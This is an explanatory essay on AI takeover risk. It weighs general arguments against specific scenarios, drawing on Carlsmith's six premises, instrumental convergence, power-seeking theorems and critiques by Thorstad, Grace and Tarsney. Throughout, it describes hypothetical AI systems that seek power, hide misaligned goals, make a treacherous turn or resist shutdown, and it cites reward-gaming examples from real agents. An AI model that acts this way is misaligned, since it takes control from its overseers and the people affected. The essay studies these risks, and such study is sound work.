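# Can general descriptions of AI takeover risk be useful when the specific scenario is unknown?

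## What is a general description of AI takeover, and what does it leave open?

An AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems with goals that humans would reject make the most important decisions about the future. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener each raised a version of this worry in the early decades of computing. Regulators have since taken it up. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to assess four systemic risks, including "loss of control" (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, 2026).

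Most arguments for worrying about AI takeover don't explain how it would happen. Even a long and careful argument may not specify whether the danger comes from one AI system or thousands, whether it builds over weeks or decades, or what work the AI was doing when the trouble began. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment written for governments, presents this as a practical difficulty for policymakers, who have to prepare for a risk whose "likelihood, nature, and timing remains unusually ambiguous".

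### Terms

Policymakers tend to use the related term *loss of control*. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it means that one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and that regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compared a range of definitions and found that they differ on how capable the AI has to be and whether people could ever regain control. Uuk and colleagues distinguish active loss of control, where AI systems work around or against human oversight, from passive loss of control, where people hand over decisions until oversight stops being practical. A takeover could come about either way, because its definition concerns who ends up deciding and with what goals.

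A system is *misaligned* when it pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend. This differs from incompetence, in which a system has the right goal but fails at it. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) gives the example of an AI system that is supposed to make money on the stock market but misjudges a share price. A misaligned system is more like an employee who steals from the company than one who gives a bad presentation.

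Writers disagree about whose intentions count when defining misalignment. *Clarifying AI X-risk* (DeepMind AGI safety team, 2022) uses the designers' intentions, while the international report adds those of users and society. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) links the aim of avoiding takeover to a definition that leaves out intentions and counts a system as misaligned if it optimises for undesirable effects in the real world. An AI that faithfully helps a criminal user is misaligned under this definition, even though it is aligned with that user.

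*Power-seeking* means trying to gain or keep resources, access or influence beyond what humans have granted. Plenty of misaligned behaviour doesn't involve this. Carlsmith imagines an AI that runs an electrical grid and, because of a flaw in its objectives, cuts off one of two towns during certain storms. People may get hurt, but the AI is not trying to hack into more computers or stop engineers from removing it. The usual reason for expecting power-seeking is *instrumental convergence*, the claim that the same means, such as resources and staying in operation, would be useful to agents with many different goals. General arguments rely heavily on this claim because it offers a way to predict something about an AI's behaviour without knowing its goals.

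A *scenario* is a concrete account of one possible course of events, with actors, steps and often dates. A *threat model* is a causal account of how a harm comes about, specific enough to show where someone could interrupt it. Shah, in *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, splits a threat model into a development model (how people come to build powerful AI) and a risk model (how that AI leads to catastrophe). The DeepMind team used the same split for the threat model its members found most likely. In its development model, companies scale up neural networks and fine-tune them on human feedback. In its risk model, a system picks up an unintended goal, seeks power and hides that it is doing so. The threat model includes no company names or dates, so many scenarios would fit it. The term is used loosely, however, and Uuk and colleagues also apply it to broad arguments such as Carlsmith's.

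### The spectrum

Sam Clarke proposed in 2021 sorting arguments about AI by how detailed they are. The argument at the general end is that world-transforming AI may plausibly arrive this century and that, if it does, influencing it is probably one of the best chances to improve the long-term future. This argument does not mention takeover. An argument at the specific end depends on a particular story of failure being plausible. Most arguments fall somewhere between, and Clarke thought that people often lose track of how specific an argument is. Expert disagreement about which scenarios are plausible weakens only arguments that depend on a particular scenario, but a sceptic may treat it as a reason to reject the whole case.

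*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) is a well-known example of a specific takeover scenario. It tells a month-by-month story about a fictional American company called OpenBrain, with one ending in which humans keep control and another in which they lose it. The table compares the second ending with two more general descriptions of the same risk. The middle description condenses Carlsmith's argument.

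| Statement | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| AI could take control against human wishes. | Very little. If it comes true, humans have not kept the main decisions, and no human group is ruling through obedient AI. |
| Before 2070, developers could build AI systems that make plans and understand what power would do for them. Some would have flawed objectives, seek power as a result, and permanently disempower humanity. | Also a takeover after 2070, a takeover by systems that never sought power, and a loss of control that humans later reverse. |
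| In September 2027, OpenBrain could have a misaligned AI researcher, Agent-4, that is better than any human. Agent-4 would design its successor to serve its own aims, and by 2030 AI would have taken control. | Also every other company, year and route. |

Each statement is more specific than the one before, so any future that fits the third also fits the other two. Each added detail excludes some futures in which humans still lose control. The second statement, for example, excludes passive takeover, in which people come to depend on AI systems that never tried to gain anything.

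Clarke placed two influential works between the ends. One is Ngo's *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), which presents a "second species" argument. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with broad abilities at or above the human level.) Ngo argues that humans control the world through intelligence, coordination and technology, so if they build autonomous AIs that are better at all three and have goals that conflict with human goals, humanity could become only the second most powerful species on Earth. The argument is fairly specific, since takeover is the only danger from AI it covers and many of its steps depend on developers continuing to use machine learning. But it does not depend on any one kind of takeover. Ngo describes two kinds of disaster, one in which many AIs gain influence inside companies and institutions, and another in which a single AI seizes control through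 technological breakthroughs.

Carlsmith's report builds its case from six premises. Carlsmith puts less weight than earlier writers on extremely rapid progress or on one actor dominating the world, and meant the analysis to cover one system or many, and fast or slow progress. The report is therefore quite exact about what the AI systems are like but leaves open how events unfold. Placing arguments on a single scale from general to specific tends to hide that they can be detailed about some things and not others.

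### Number, speed and place

The first unknown is the *number of systems*. Control might pass to one model in one company's data centre, or to thousands of different systems that run factories, banks and government offices, none of them dominant. It is also unclear how to count copies of the same system. In *AI 2027*, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 are at work, and the company's staff talk about them as one thing.

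*Takeoff speed* is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. In *AI 2027*, AI matches the best human programmers in March 2027 and is much better than the best humans at every cognitive task by December. Kokotajlo and colleagues thought progress over that year could plausibly be about five times slower or faster. Speed affects how much time people have to respond. Ngo expects it to be much easier to agree on what to do if AI passes human level over decades than over weeks or months. Speed differs from suddenness, since progress can be very fast without any single jump.

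Stix and colleagues define *deployment context* as an AI system's intended use combined with its specific environment, and count critical infrastructure, the military and AI research itself among the high-stakes contexts. The same programming model could help a student with homework or write the code that trains its own successor. Ngo gives the example of a modern human dropped into the Stone Age, who would know far more than anyone else alive but still would not take over the world, partly because one person can only be in one place at a time and would have little infrastructure to use. An AI with internet access and thousands of copies would be less limited in both respects.

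Ngo says the outcome also depends on how well people can see what AI systems are planning and how well governments and companies cooperate, and both are open questions. A writer can either argue for particular answers to such questions or assume them. In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, which concerns many interacting harms from AI, Bales (2025) assumes that no single actor dominates the world and that change stays slow enough for humans to engage with. The model applies to futures in which those assumptions hold, and because Bales states them at the outset, readers can see which futures it leaves aside.

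### How the question arose

Early discussion did specify how many AI systems would be involved and how fast they would advance. Adamczewski (2019), in *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, traces this answer to Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which relied on the assumption that superintelligent AI would probably arrive through a sudden jump in one system's abilities. (The book has other scenarios, but people remember this one, often as "brain in a box".) The jump explained how a single system could get far enough ahead to defeat all opposition, and why people could not fix the problem by trial and error. It also made a "treacherous turn" likely, in which an AI behaves well until it is strong enough to stop doing so.

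Critics questioned the assumption that AI abilities would jump suddenly. In *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020) interviewed the researcher Ben Garfinkel about the brain-in-a-box picture and what follows if progress is smooth. Ngo collected some of the main objections to a jump: many competing teams are trying to build general abilities into AI, so easy wins that would allow a large jump are unlikely to remain; the supply of computing power grows fairly continuously; and earlier technologies mostly improved step by step, as chess programs did over decades. If progress is gradual, rivals stay close behind the leader, and weaker systems should make clumsy attempts at deception that people can catch and learn from.

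Several different pictures then replaced the old one. Paul Christiano and Katja Grace kept misalignment as the source of danger but dropped the jump. In Christiano's version, AI systems gradually come to run companies and institutions, until humans could no longer recover if many of those systems failed together. By 2021, researchers could compare seven prominent takeover scenarios. *AI 2027*, however, returns to a fast takeoff centred on one company, although the company's rivals are only months behind and the speed comes from AI automating AI research.

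People who followed this history disagree about what happened to the argument. Adamczewski saw a shift from one argument to several others. Carlsmith saw some drift but a constant core, the idea that advanced artificial agents would be very powerful and might have reason to disempower humans if their objectives were flawed. These views are compatible. The broad conclusion stayed the same while the reasons for it changed, so it needed support from the newer arguments. Adamczewski observed that these were generally presented in less detail than the old ones, which was a real weakness in the general case as it stood in 2019.

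### Likelihood, persuasion and action

Adamczewski wanted people to say which argument persuaded them, because the answer affects how strong the case is, which strategies make sense, and whether sceptics and sympathetic outsiders misunderstand it. Assessing the case, choosing a strategy and explaining the case to others are separate uses for a description, and the right amount of detail differs between them.

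Extra detail makes estimates of how likely the risk is less reliable unless evidence supports it. The DeepMind team tried to include detail only where it was useful, because a more specific threat model is more likely to be wrong.

A specific story, however, is more persuasive. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote a story with specific dates partly because claims about the future are "often frustratingly vague". In episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026), Lifland said that the story perhaps needed more strange events, since the real future will probably contain some. But any exact event of that kind is very unlikely, and including it would give critics something to mock.

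Choosing what to do about AI takeover risk requires an account of how a takeover would come about. Shah considers an AI that maximises some fixed measure of value. The danger is easy to describe, and remedies come to mind, such as limiting how hard the system optimises. But Shah could not say how likely the danger was without an account of how anyone would build such a system. Language models posed the opposite problem: they looked like a plausible route to powerful AI, but without an account of how they would cause a catastrophe, there was nothing to fix. Clarke and Shah later debated which kind of argument newcomers should hear first.

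A general description alone can be enough to decide whether to pay attention to AI takeover at all. Ngo borrows an analogy from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. If a message from space announced that aliens would land sometime in the next century, people could doubt both the message and the aliens' hostility and still have good reason to put a lot of effort into preparing. But Ngo adds that if the chance of an AI catastrophe were really far below 1%, there would probably be some basic confusion in the concepts and arguments, which researchers should clear up before they start work on making AI safer.

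## What does the general argument claim, and how well is it supported?

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* is a good place to look for such confusion, because Carlsmith splits the case into premises that readers can accept or reject separately. The premises concern AI systems with three properties. They have *advanced capabilities*, meaning that they outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. They plan, using a model of the world to choose actions that serve their objectives. They also have *strategic awareness*, meaning that their model is good enough to work out what would happen if they got more computing power or stopped people from turning them off. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, plans but lacks strategic awareness because its model covers only the board.

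The claim is that all six premises below will be true by 2070. Each one assumes that those above it hold.

| Premise | Number of systems | Takeoff speed | Deployment context |
|---|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems. | Open. One "system" may have many parts. | Open. There is only a deadline. | Open |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them. | Open | Open | Assumes valuable work that calls for planning with a broad picture of the world |
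| It is much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways when in use than to build systems that would, but still look attractive to deploy. | Open | Open | Depends on the situations that systems meet in use |
| Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, with large effects (say, over $1 trillion of damage in total). | Open. The damage is a total across systems. | Open | Assumes real influence on the world, but in no particular industry |
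| This power-seeking grows until nearly all humans have permanently lost power. | Open | Open, though speed affects the chance to respond | Assumes that people fail to contain the systems |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Irrelevant |

Carlsmith lists five kinds of dramatic takeoff that people often think the argument needs: very fast progress, a sharp break with past trends, progress that leaves one actor far ahead, an explosion driven by AI improving AI, and a single system that repeatedly improves itself. Carlsmith thinks these would affect the risk but assumes none of them. The argument also doesn't require a single winner. Carlsmith points out that chimpanzees are at the mercy of humans even though no one human rules the world.

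Deployment context is harder to leave out. The premise about incentives would fail if systems without broad plans could do all the valuable work. Translating languages and classifying proteins don't seem to require such plans, and Carlsmith would find it "a substantial source of comfort" if other tasks turned out the same way. The premise about difficulty concerns the situations a system would encounter when deployed, so the same system could be safe in one job and dangerous in another.

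In Carlsmith's argument, the danger comes from AI systems that do well in tests. He doesn't expect companies to release AI that openly disobeys them, because it would be useless. He imagines scientists who engineer chimpanzees to be cleverer than humans and reward them with food and entertainment for solving problems. Once the chimps can design a vaccine during a pandemic or win an election for a client, somebody will put them to work outside the laboratory. The same incentive to deploy useful systems could arise in many industries, so the argument doesn't have to name one.

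Carlsmith put the chance that all six premises are true at about 5% in 2021 and above 10% a year later. He treats the link between bad objectives and power-seeking as one of the places where the reasoning is most likely to mislead, and most of the criticism also concerns this link.

### Instrumental convergence

The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro described the idea in 2008, and Bostrom developed it in a 2012 paper and in *Superintelligence*. Even if nobody knows what an AI system's goal is, staying in operation will usually help the system achieve it, because the system can do nothing once people switch it off. Keeping the same goal will usually help too. If someone changed a machine's goal from making as many paperclips as possible to making as few as possible, the world would end up with fewer paperclips. Greater intelligence, better technology and more resources would also help with almost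 any goal. A system that plans with an accurate model of the world can work this out, so it has a reason to pursue these means unless something in its objectives counts against them.

This is also true of systems with good objectives, but good objectives can include limits on how to gain power. Carlsmith therefore limits his claim to misaligned systems. He argues that if a system plans strategically in pursuit of a bad objective, we should expect it by default to seek power in unintended ways in at least some situations.

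Carlsmith gives an early example of simple AI agents learning to control resources without any direct reward for it. OpenAI trained two teams of agents to play hide and seek in a simulated space with movable blocks and ramps. It rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for spotting them. Both teams learned to control the blocks and ramps, and the hiders learned to lock the ramps away before the seekers could use them. It isn't clear how much planning the agents did.

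Carlsmith presents instrumental convergence as an empirical claim, so it could turn out to be false. The AI that cuts off one of two towns could plan this carefully without ever considering a plan that involved gaining power. Training might encourage this, because developers would penalise any power-seeking they saw. But the system would have to understand the world well enough to see that power would help and still reliably ignore that fact, which Carlsmith suspects would be delicate to arrange.

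Many intelligent people show little interest in power, which is a common objection to the argument. Carlsmith replies that their interest depends on how hard power is to get. Few people devote their lives to starting a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars. An AI that could gain power easily would be more like someone crossing the street.

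### From useful to pursued

Bostrom's definition of instrumental convergence runs two claims together. It begins with the observation that certain means would help with many goals, and infers that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates these claims and adds a third:

- *Goal Realization*: some means would improve an agent's chances of achieving its goal, for many goals and in many situations.
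- *Goal Pursuit*: many intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those means.
- *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*: many intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently and catastrophically lose power.

Thorstad thinks the argument for takeover risk needs the strongest claim, but that its defenders mostly support the weakest. Agents have several goals, and something that serves one may damage the others. For example, money would help with many of Thorstad's goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank, even with a guarantee of getting away with it, because Thorstad also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the law.

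The same problem affects the claim that AI systems would resist being switched off. Thorstad (2026) points out in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that staying on might serve one of a system's goals while conflicting with another, such as respect for what people want. Moreover, in the cases that matter for takeover, the system's actions would lead to catastrophe, which would set back many goals. Experiments in which some current models avoided shutdown don't settle this, because nothing catastrophic was at stake.

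Thorstad is right that the usefulness of power doesn't by itself show that an agent will seek it, let alone take over. But Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is in some ways a stronger claim than Carlsmith needs, because it concerns a wide range of intelligent agents, each seeking a great deal of power. Carlsmith's premises require only that *some* deployed systems seek power and that the effects add up. A thousand systems that each took a modest amount of control could together disempower people, even if none of them aimed to take over.

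Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, describes a less demanding argument for concern. If agents tend by default to seek power, and alignment is hard, then developers shouldn't be extremely confident before deployment that they have trained the tendency out. For a very capable system, modest doubt might be reason enough to worry. This version is easier to defend, but it supports only the weaker conclusion that developers can't yet rule out takeover, not that takeover is likely.

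### Theorems about resources

Several researchers have tried to prove that agents would seek power whatever their goals. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) examines in detail one of the earliest models, which Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares published in 2015. The model divides the universe into regions. At each step, an agent divides its resources among the regions and acts in each, trying to get the highest total value over a fixed number of steps. A *cheap lunch* is a way of acting in a region that always returns the resources the agent put in, and sometimes more.

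Benson-Tilsen and Soares proved that if an agent doesn't care what happens in a region, taking a cheap lunch there does not make its strategy any worse. They also proved that if the extra resources would produce more value elsewhere, every optimal strategy extracts resources from that region. The same is true of a region the agent does care about, as long as the gain elsewhere is greater than the most it could lose there.

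They illustrated this with a "Bit Universe", in which each region is a collection of bits. A 1 is a store of energy, a 0 is spent, and an X is disordered. The agent can burn a 1, turning it into an X, to get one unit of energy, which it can use to turn a 0 into a 1 somewhere else. It wants as many 1s as possible but values some regions more than others.

Suppose there are two regions, each with one 1 and one 0. A 1 is worth two points in region A and one point in region H, where the humans live. The agent starts with three points. If it burns the 1 in region H and uses the energy to turn the 0 in region A into a 1, it has four. The agent therefore strips region H even though it places some value on that region. Benson-Tilsen and Soares concluded that if a superintelligent AI had no preferences about humans, anyone who expected it to leave humans alone would have to show that their resources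 weren't worth taking.

Thorstad finds this plausible but unsurprising, since people who care nothing for coffee beans grind them up every morning. The result about regions the agent does care about is more interesting, but it depends on the values designers give the agent. If a 1 were worth two points in region H and one in region A, the same agent would burn the bit in region A to help the humans. The model gives no reason to expect designers to put a low value on the human region. Thorstad adds that designers could try simple safeguards, such as telling the agent to ignore any action that people would probably judge catastrophic. These might be hard to build into a real system, but that is a claim about AI training, which the model leaves out.

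### Theorems about options

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, count options instead of resources. They use a *Markov decision process*, a standard model in which an agent moves between states by taking actions. Each state has a reward, and a discount rate, γ, sets how much later rewards count. An *optimal policy* is a rule for choosing actions that earns the most reward overall. Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

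Power(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V is the most reward the agent could get starting from state s, and R(s) is the reward for being in s. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over where it starts. The fraction at the front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

A small example shows why options matter. An agent can either shut down permanently or enter a room and settle in one of two spots, B or C. It cares only about where it ends up. Nobody knows its goal, so the table lists every way to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to the three outcomes.

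| Reward for shutting down | Reward for spot B | Reward for spot C | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Shut down |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Shut down |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Enter the room |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Enter the room |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Enter the room |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Enter the room |

Four of the six possible goals favour entering the room. If the room had ten spots, ten out of eleven would. None of these goals gives special value to survival. The agent usually enters the room because its favourite outcome is more likely to be there. The room also offers more power, as Turner and colleagues define it. If each reward were a random number between 0 and 1, the agent could expect an average of 1/2 from shutting down and 2/3 from the better of the two spots.

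Turner and colleagues proved a general version of this. Their result applies when the options that follow one action include a copy of the options that follow another, with only the labels changed, and the agent can't reach either set by a different route. Across all the ways of shuffling rewards among the states, the action with more options is then optimal at least as often as the other. They also proved a related result, which applies to shutdown, for agents that maximize long-run average reward. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid being eaten immediately, even though most of them are unrelated to the game's score.

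The proofs are about optimal policies in a finite world where the agent can see everything relevant. Real tasks are messier, and even very good trained systems are rarely optimal. Turner and colleagues expected their main conclusions to carry over, but they didn't prove it. They also found an environment in which seeking power is not optimal for most goals. They conjectured that agents would gather resources at the expense of others, but said they did not yet formally understand when power-seeking would disempower anyone else.

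### How much the theorems show

In both papers on power-seeking, Thorstad objects that these results concern the wrong kind of power. In the model that Turner and colleagues use, an agent has power when it is well placed to achieve its goals. An agent that wanted to save the whales would seek power in this sense too. Anyone arguing from these results to takeover must also explain why keeping options open would involve taking control from people. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow has argued that disempowering humans might even reduce an agent's options, because there would be fewer other agents to interact with.

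Thorstad also questions whether counting options is a good way to predict behaviour. Developers could replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large set of harmless states that an agent can never leave, in which it does things like count sheep. If the example above had ten Dreamland states alongside the two spots in the room, ten out of twelve goals would favour Dreamland. If the theorem predicts what real agents do, this gives developers an easy fix. But if a clever agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same, the number of states is not a good guide to its behaviour. This is a strong objection because it shows that the result can depend on how a modeller divides up the world.

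Shuffled goals may also be nothing like the goals that training produces. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the road and would hate to rob her. Those two values are easy to swap on paper, but hardly any upbringing would have produced the result. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that designers usually try to specify good rewards. The theorems therefore describe what to expect when nobody knows anything about an agent's goals. Finding out how much training improves on that would take evidence about real AI systems, which neither the theorems nor Thorstad's analogy provides.

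Tarsney offers the most direct defence of the underlying idea. He imagines an agent with random final goals and asks which of two positions it would choose. One position gives more power than another if it lets the agent bring about a wider range of outcomes, or make particular outcomes more likely. If one position offers everything the other does and something extra, the agent is more likely than not to choose it. If the position expands what the agent can do in every direction, as more money or computing power might, the agent is almost certain to choose it and would accept some risk to get it. These results assume that the agent consistently maximises the expected value of its goals but, unlike earlier theorems, they don't assume that it adds up rewards over time.

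But most real actions open up some possibilities and close off others, so it is often unclear which option gives more power. Tarsney proves that no definition of power can settle every such case if it also has to predict what agents with unknown goals would do. The predictions improve when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. It is easier to imagine one system far ahead of its rivals getting such a chance than thousands of systems that keep each other in check, so the number of systems matters, though Carlsmith tried to leave that detail open.

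Gallow argues that random goals create only a bias towards certain choices. In a narrower reply, *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that if a goal requires an AI to keep running for some time, shutting it down early sets the goal back by definition. This is a good reason to expect such systems to treat shutdown as a setback. It doesn't show that they would try to take power from people, or care only about avoiding shutdown.

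### How bad would the goals be?

Another way to defend the claim, besides the theorems, is to argue that developers will build misaligned systems and that these systems would seek power on a disastrous scale. Thorstad replies that misalignment comes in degrees. An AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but not dangerous. For a takeover, a system would have to care far too little about disempowering people, or care so much about something else that it outweighed this harm.

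Many AI systems have learned the wrong goal. One agent, rewarded for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see, put a bucket over its head. Another learned to open chests with keys, then started collecting keys and ignoring the chests. Thorstad notes that many such systems were very simple and that none of the errors came close to the scale a takeover would require. Language models understand instructions much better than those systems. Thorstad asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

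That answer is good evidence that the model understood the problem, but weaker evidence about what a much more capable system would do, since a system can know what people want without being motivated by it. Thorstad accepts that a system with bad goals might have reasons to hide them, in which case a good answer would reveal little about its goals.

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), responds to some writers' worry that leaving a single element out of an AI's values would ruin the future. Grace compares this to drawing a face from memory and forgetting the nose, which a child might do but AI systems trained on many photographs almost never do. If AI learns human values as well as it learns faces, the remaining errors may be small enough to live with, since people's values differ from each other anyway. Grace makes an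 exception for a system that only pretends to have the intended values so that people will release it. Its real values could be almost anything, so the argument depends heavily on how likely training is to produce such a system.

Grace also doubts that useful AI has to pursue goals relentlessly. An ordinary thermostat keeps a room at a set temperature. A smarter one might control the windows, and an extreme one might build a mining empire to pay for better heating. Buyers want something more capable than the ordinary thermostat, but they have good reasons to avoid the extreme one. Many useful systems may also have only near-term goals, as people usually do, and so have little reason to plan a takeover.

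Carlsmith's argument partly avoids this objection, because it doesn't assume that AI systems maximise anything. It does assume that they plan consistently enough for people to predict they will seek power when it would help. Grace also imagined that most demand would be for systems such as image generators, which turn one thing into another without trying to change the world. That now looks less likely. Tarsney describes *language agents*, which take an objective from a user, make a plan and carry it out, adjusting as they go. These agents bring real AI systems closer to what Carlsmith described, though they don't show that the systems' goals are bad or long-term.

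### Would AI systems be able to take power?

An AI with bad goals would still need the power to achieve them. Grace argues that people get most of their power from society and very little from individual intelligence. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average person today can order drinks from across the ocean. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann working on it. An AI somewhat smarter than any human might therefore have a limited effect by itself. It might lack money, legal rights, allies and people's trust.

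Grace recognises that AI systems may be better than people at absorbing knowledge and working together, so these obstacles might only slow them down. The obstacles count most against a quick takeover by a few systems slightly more capable than humans, and less if AI systems come to do most of the world's work.

How hard it is to take power matters just as much. Grace gives the example that controlling the universe would in theory help her get things she wants, such as romance, but would take far too much effort to be worth considering. An AI would choose takeover only if it were both possible and better than the alternatives. Carlsmith uses the example of a billion-dollar cheque to show that people who would never work for power might still accept it when it is easy to get. Grace and Carlsmith agree that difficulty matters but disagree about how easily advanced AI could gain power, which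 can't be determined from instrumental convergence.

Grace's broadest objection is that a similar argument would apply to corporations. They pursue goals that differ from humanity's, and they can do far more than any individual. They cause problems, but few people expect them to end human control. Carlsmith notes in a footnote that corporations, unlike AI systems, are made of humans, so human abilities limit them and human values guide them. An organisation run entirely by AI would have neither restraint. This is a reasonable reason to treat AI differently, but the argument must then include facts about how AI differs from powerful human organisations, and not only the general claim that powerful things with different goals are dangerous.

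Grace still considers existential risk from AI a reasonable concern, but doesn't see how anyone could conclude that catastrophe is overwhelmingly likely. Thorstad's objections support a similar position. They show that leading arguments don't establish the strong claim, though Thorstad doesn't try to prove that AI systems won't seek power. The papers on the theorems, instrumental convergence and shutdown are all by Thorstad, so they should count as one critic's case.

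### Which gaps could a scenario fill?

Grace follows each objection with a sketch of a world in which the objection is correct. In one, no takeover happens, and superintelligent systems try to increase Amazon's market share while broadly staying within the law. People buy enormous amounts and wonder whether it is too much, but killing everyone is never the best way to sell more. Someone who expects takeover could respond with an equally concrete account of why the benefits of power would outweigh the drawbacks.

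Such an account could explain how a system got access to money, computers or weapons, how many copies were running, and why people kept using it after the first signs of trouble. It could also supply the step missing from the theorems by showing why a particular system would have to disempower people to stay in operation. And it could describe how an AI came to have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the condition under which Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence is most useful for prediction. If nobody could write a believable account like this, that would be a reason to doubt the general argument.

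A scenario can't show what values training will produce, how consistently AI systems pursue their goals, or how often developers would miss a dangerous goal. Those questions call for experiments on real systems, because a writer can give the AI in a scenario a terrible secret goal whether or not real training would produce one. One believable scenario could help show that some agents might seek power, but it can't show that a wide range of agents would.

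A scenario also cannot settle Carlsmith's last premise, that losing power would be an existential catastrophe. People could agree on every event in a scenario where AI systems come to make all the important decisions and still disagree about whether humanity's potential had been destroyed, because that depends partly on what is worth valuing.

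## Can takeover be likely when no single path to it is?

Even a beginner can be almost certain that Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human, will beat them, though only a player as good as Stockfish could predict its moves. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, use this example in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page that accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They expect that the smarter AI systems acting in the real world are, the harder it is to predict what they will do, and the easier it is to predict that they will achieve their aims.

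If that is right, people can doubt every particular scenario and still expect a takeover. But the prediction about chess is reliable for specific reasons that apply much less well to AI and humanity.

Chess has fixed rules, so both players know which moves are possible. Nobody knows all the rules of the real world, and Yudkowsky (2016) argues in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* that this leaves a smarter opponent more room to use methods that people couldn't foresee. The real world also gives people options that chess players lack, such as cutting the power to a data centre, getting help from other AI systems, or deciding not to deploy the AI at all.

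Chess players also have exactly opposed aims, because one can win only if the other loses. Stockfish's skill makes the result predictable once a game has begun. The most disputed part of the general argument is whether AI systems will have goals that conflict with people's and will seek power as a result, and chess provides no evidence about this.

Finally, chess programs have been beating the best humans for years, whereas there is no comparable record for takeover because no AI has taken over the world. Even in a board game, a short record can mislead. In March 2016, Yudkowsky posted an essay about the Go program AlphaGo while it was winning its third game in a row against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. He suggested that the experts who thought they saw mistakes in its play had failed to understand it. After AlphaGo lost the next game, he added that it was probably "superhuman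 with bugs", and that a few of the moves that looked stupid really were stupid.

The chess argument supports the claim that if AI systems are much better than people at whatever decides the contest, and are trying to win it, people's inability to guess their methods is no reason to expect the systems to fail. This is a good answer to people who reject the risk because nobody can explain exactly how an AI would take over, but it doesn't show how likely AI systems are to meet those two conditions.

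### Playing with fewer pieces

Both sides in chess also start with equal forces. An amateur rated about 1100 tested how much this matters by removing some of Stockfish's pieces before the game. Stockfish 14 has an estimated rating of 3549, which would give the amateur about a 1 in 1.3 million chance of winning an ordinary game.

| Pieces removed from Stockfish's side | Amateur's results |
|---|---|
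| One knight | Lost every game |
| One rook | First win after about 50 games |
| Two bishops | Won about half |
| Queen | Won 9 out of 10 |

With the extra queen, the amateur tried to avoid serious blunders and exchange pieces at every opportunity, which made the queen count for more and left Stockfish fewer pieces to set traps with. The extra rook was less useful, because a rook usually stays in the corner until late in the game, and by then Stockfish had often won back the difference.

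Stockfish isn't designed for handicap games, however, and programs designed for them do far better. Developers of another program, Leela, made versions optimised against a simulated human who makes mistakes, according to the forum thread *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*. *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, by the chess grandmaster Larry Kaufman, describes three matches between these versions and Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best human players. Nakamura lost 14–2 when Leela started without a knight, lost 9.5–4.5 when it started without a rook, and drew a match of very fast games when it started without its queen. In another post, Kaufman reported that a player on the website Lichess needed a blitz rating of 2767 to break even against Leela without its queen when Leela had white, and 2607 when it had black. The amateur's rating for the same type of game was about 1200.

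A big enough advantage in material can therefore outweigh a huge advantage in skill, but the amount needed depends on both players. It takes much more to beat an opponent that has learned what mistakes people tend to make. The amateur thought that people might have a similar advantage over a rogue AI if they caught it early, since they would control the armies and the AI would still depend on them for electricity and computers. But nobody knows what in the real world would be equivalent to a queen. Unlike chess, the real world also has secrets, new technologies and people who switch sides, and the amateur thought these would all favour the more intelligent side.

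People can also give away their advantage in resources by putting AI systems in charge of factories, networks and weapons before a conflict begins. Predicting the winner therefore requires some idea of what the AI controls at the start, which the most general arguments for takeover leave out.

### How the chances of different paths combine

A scenario can never be more likely than the general claim it falls under, because every future that fits the scenario also fits the claim. Yet experiments have found that people often judge the more detailed version to be more likely. The general claim can be much more likely than any single scenario under it, because there may be many such scenarios.

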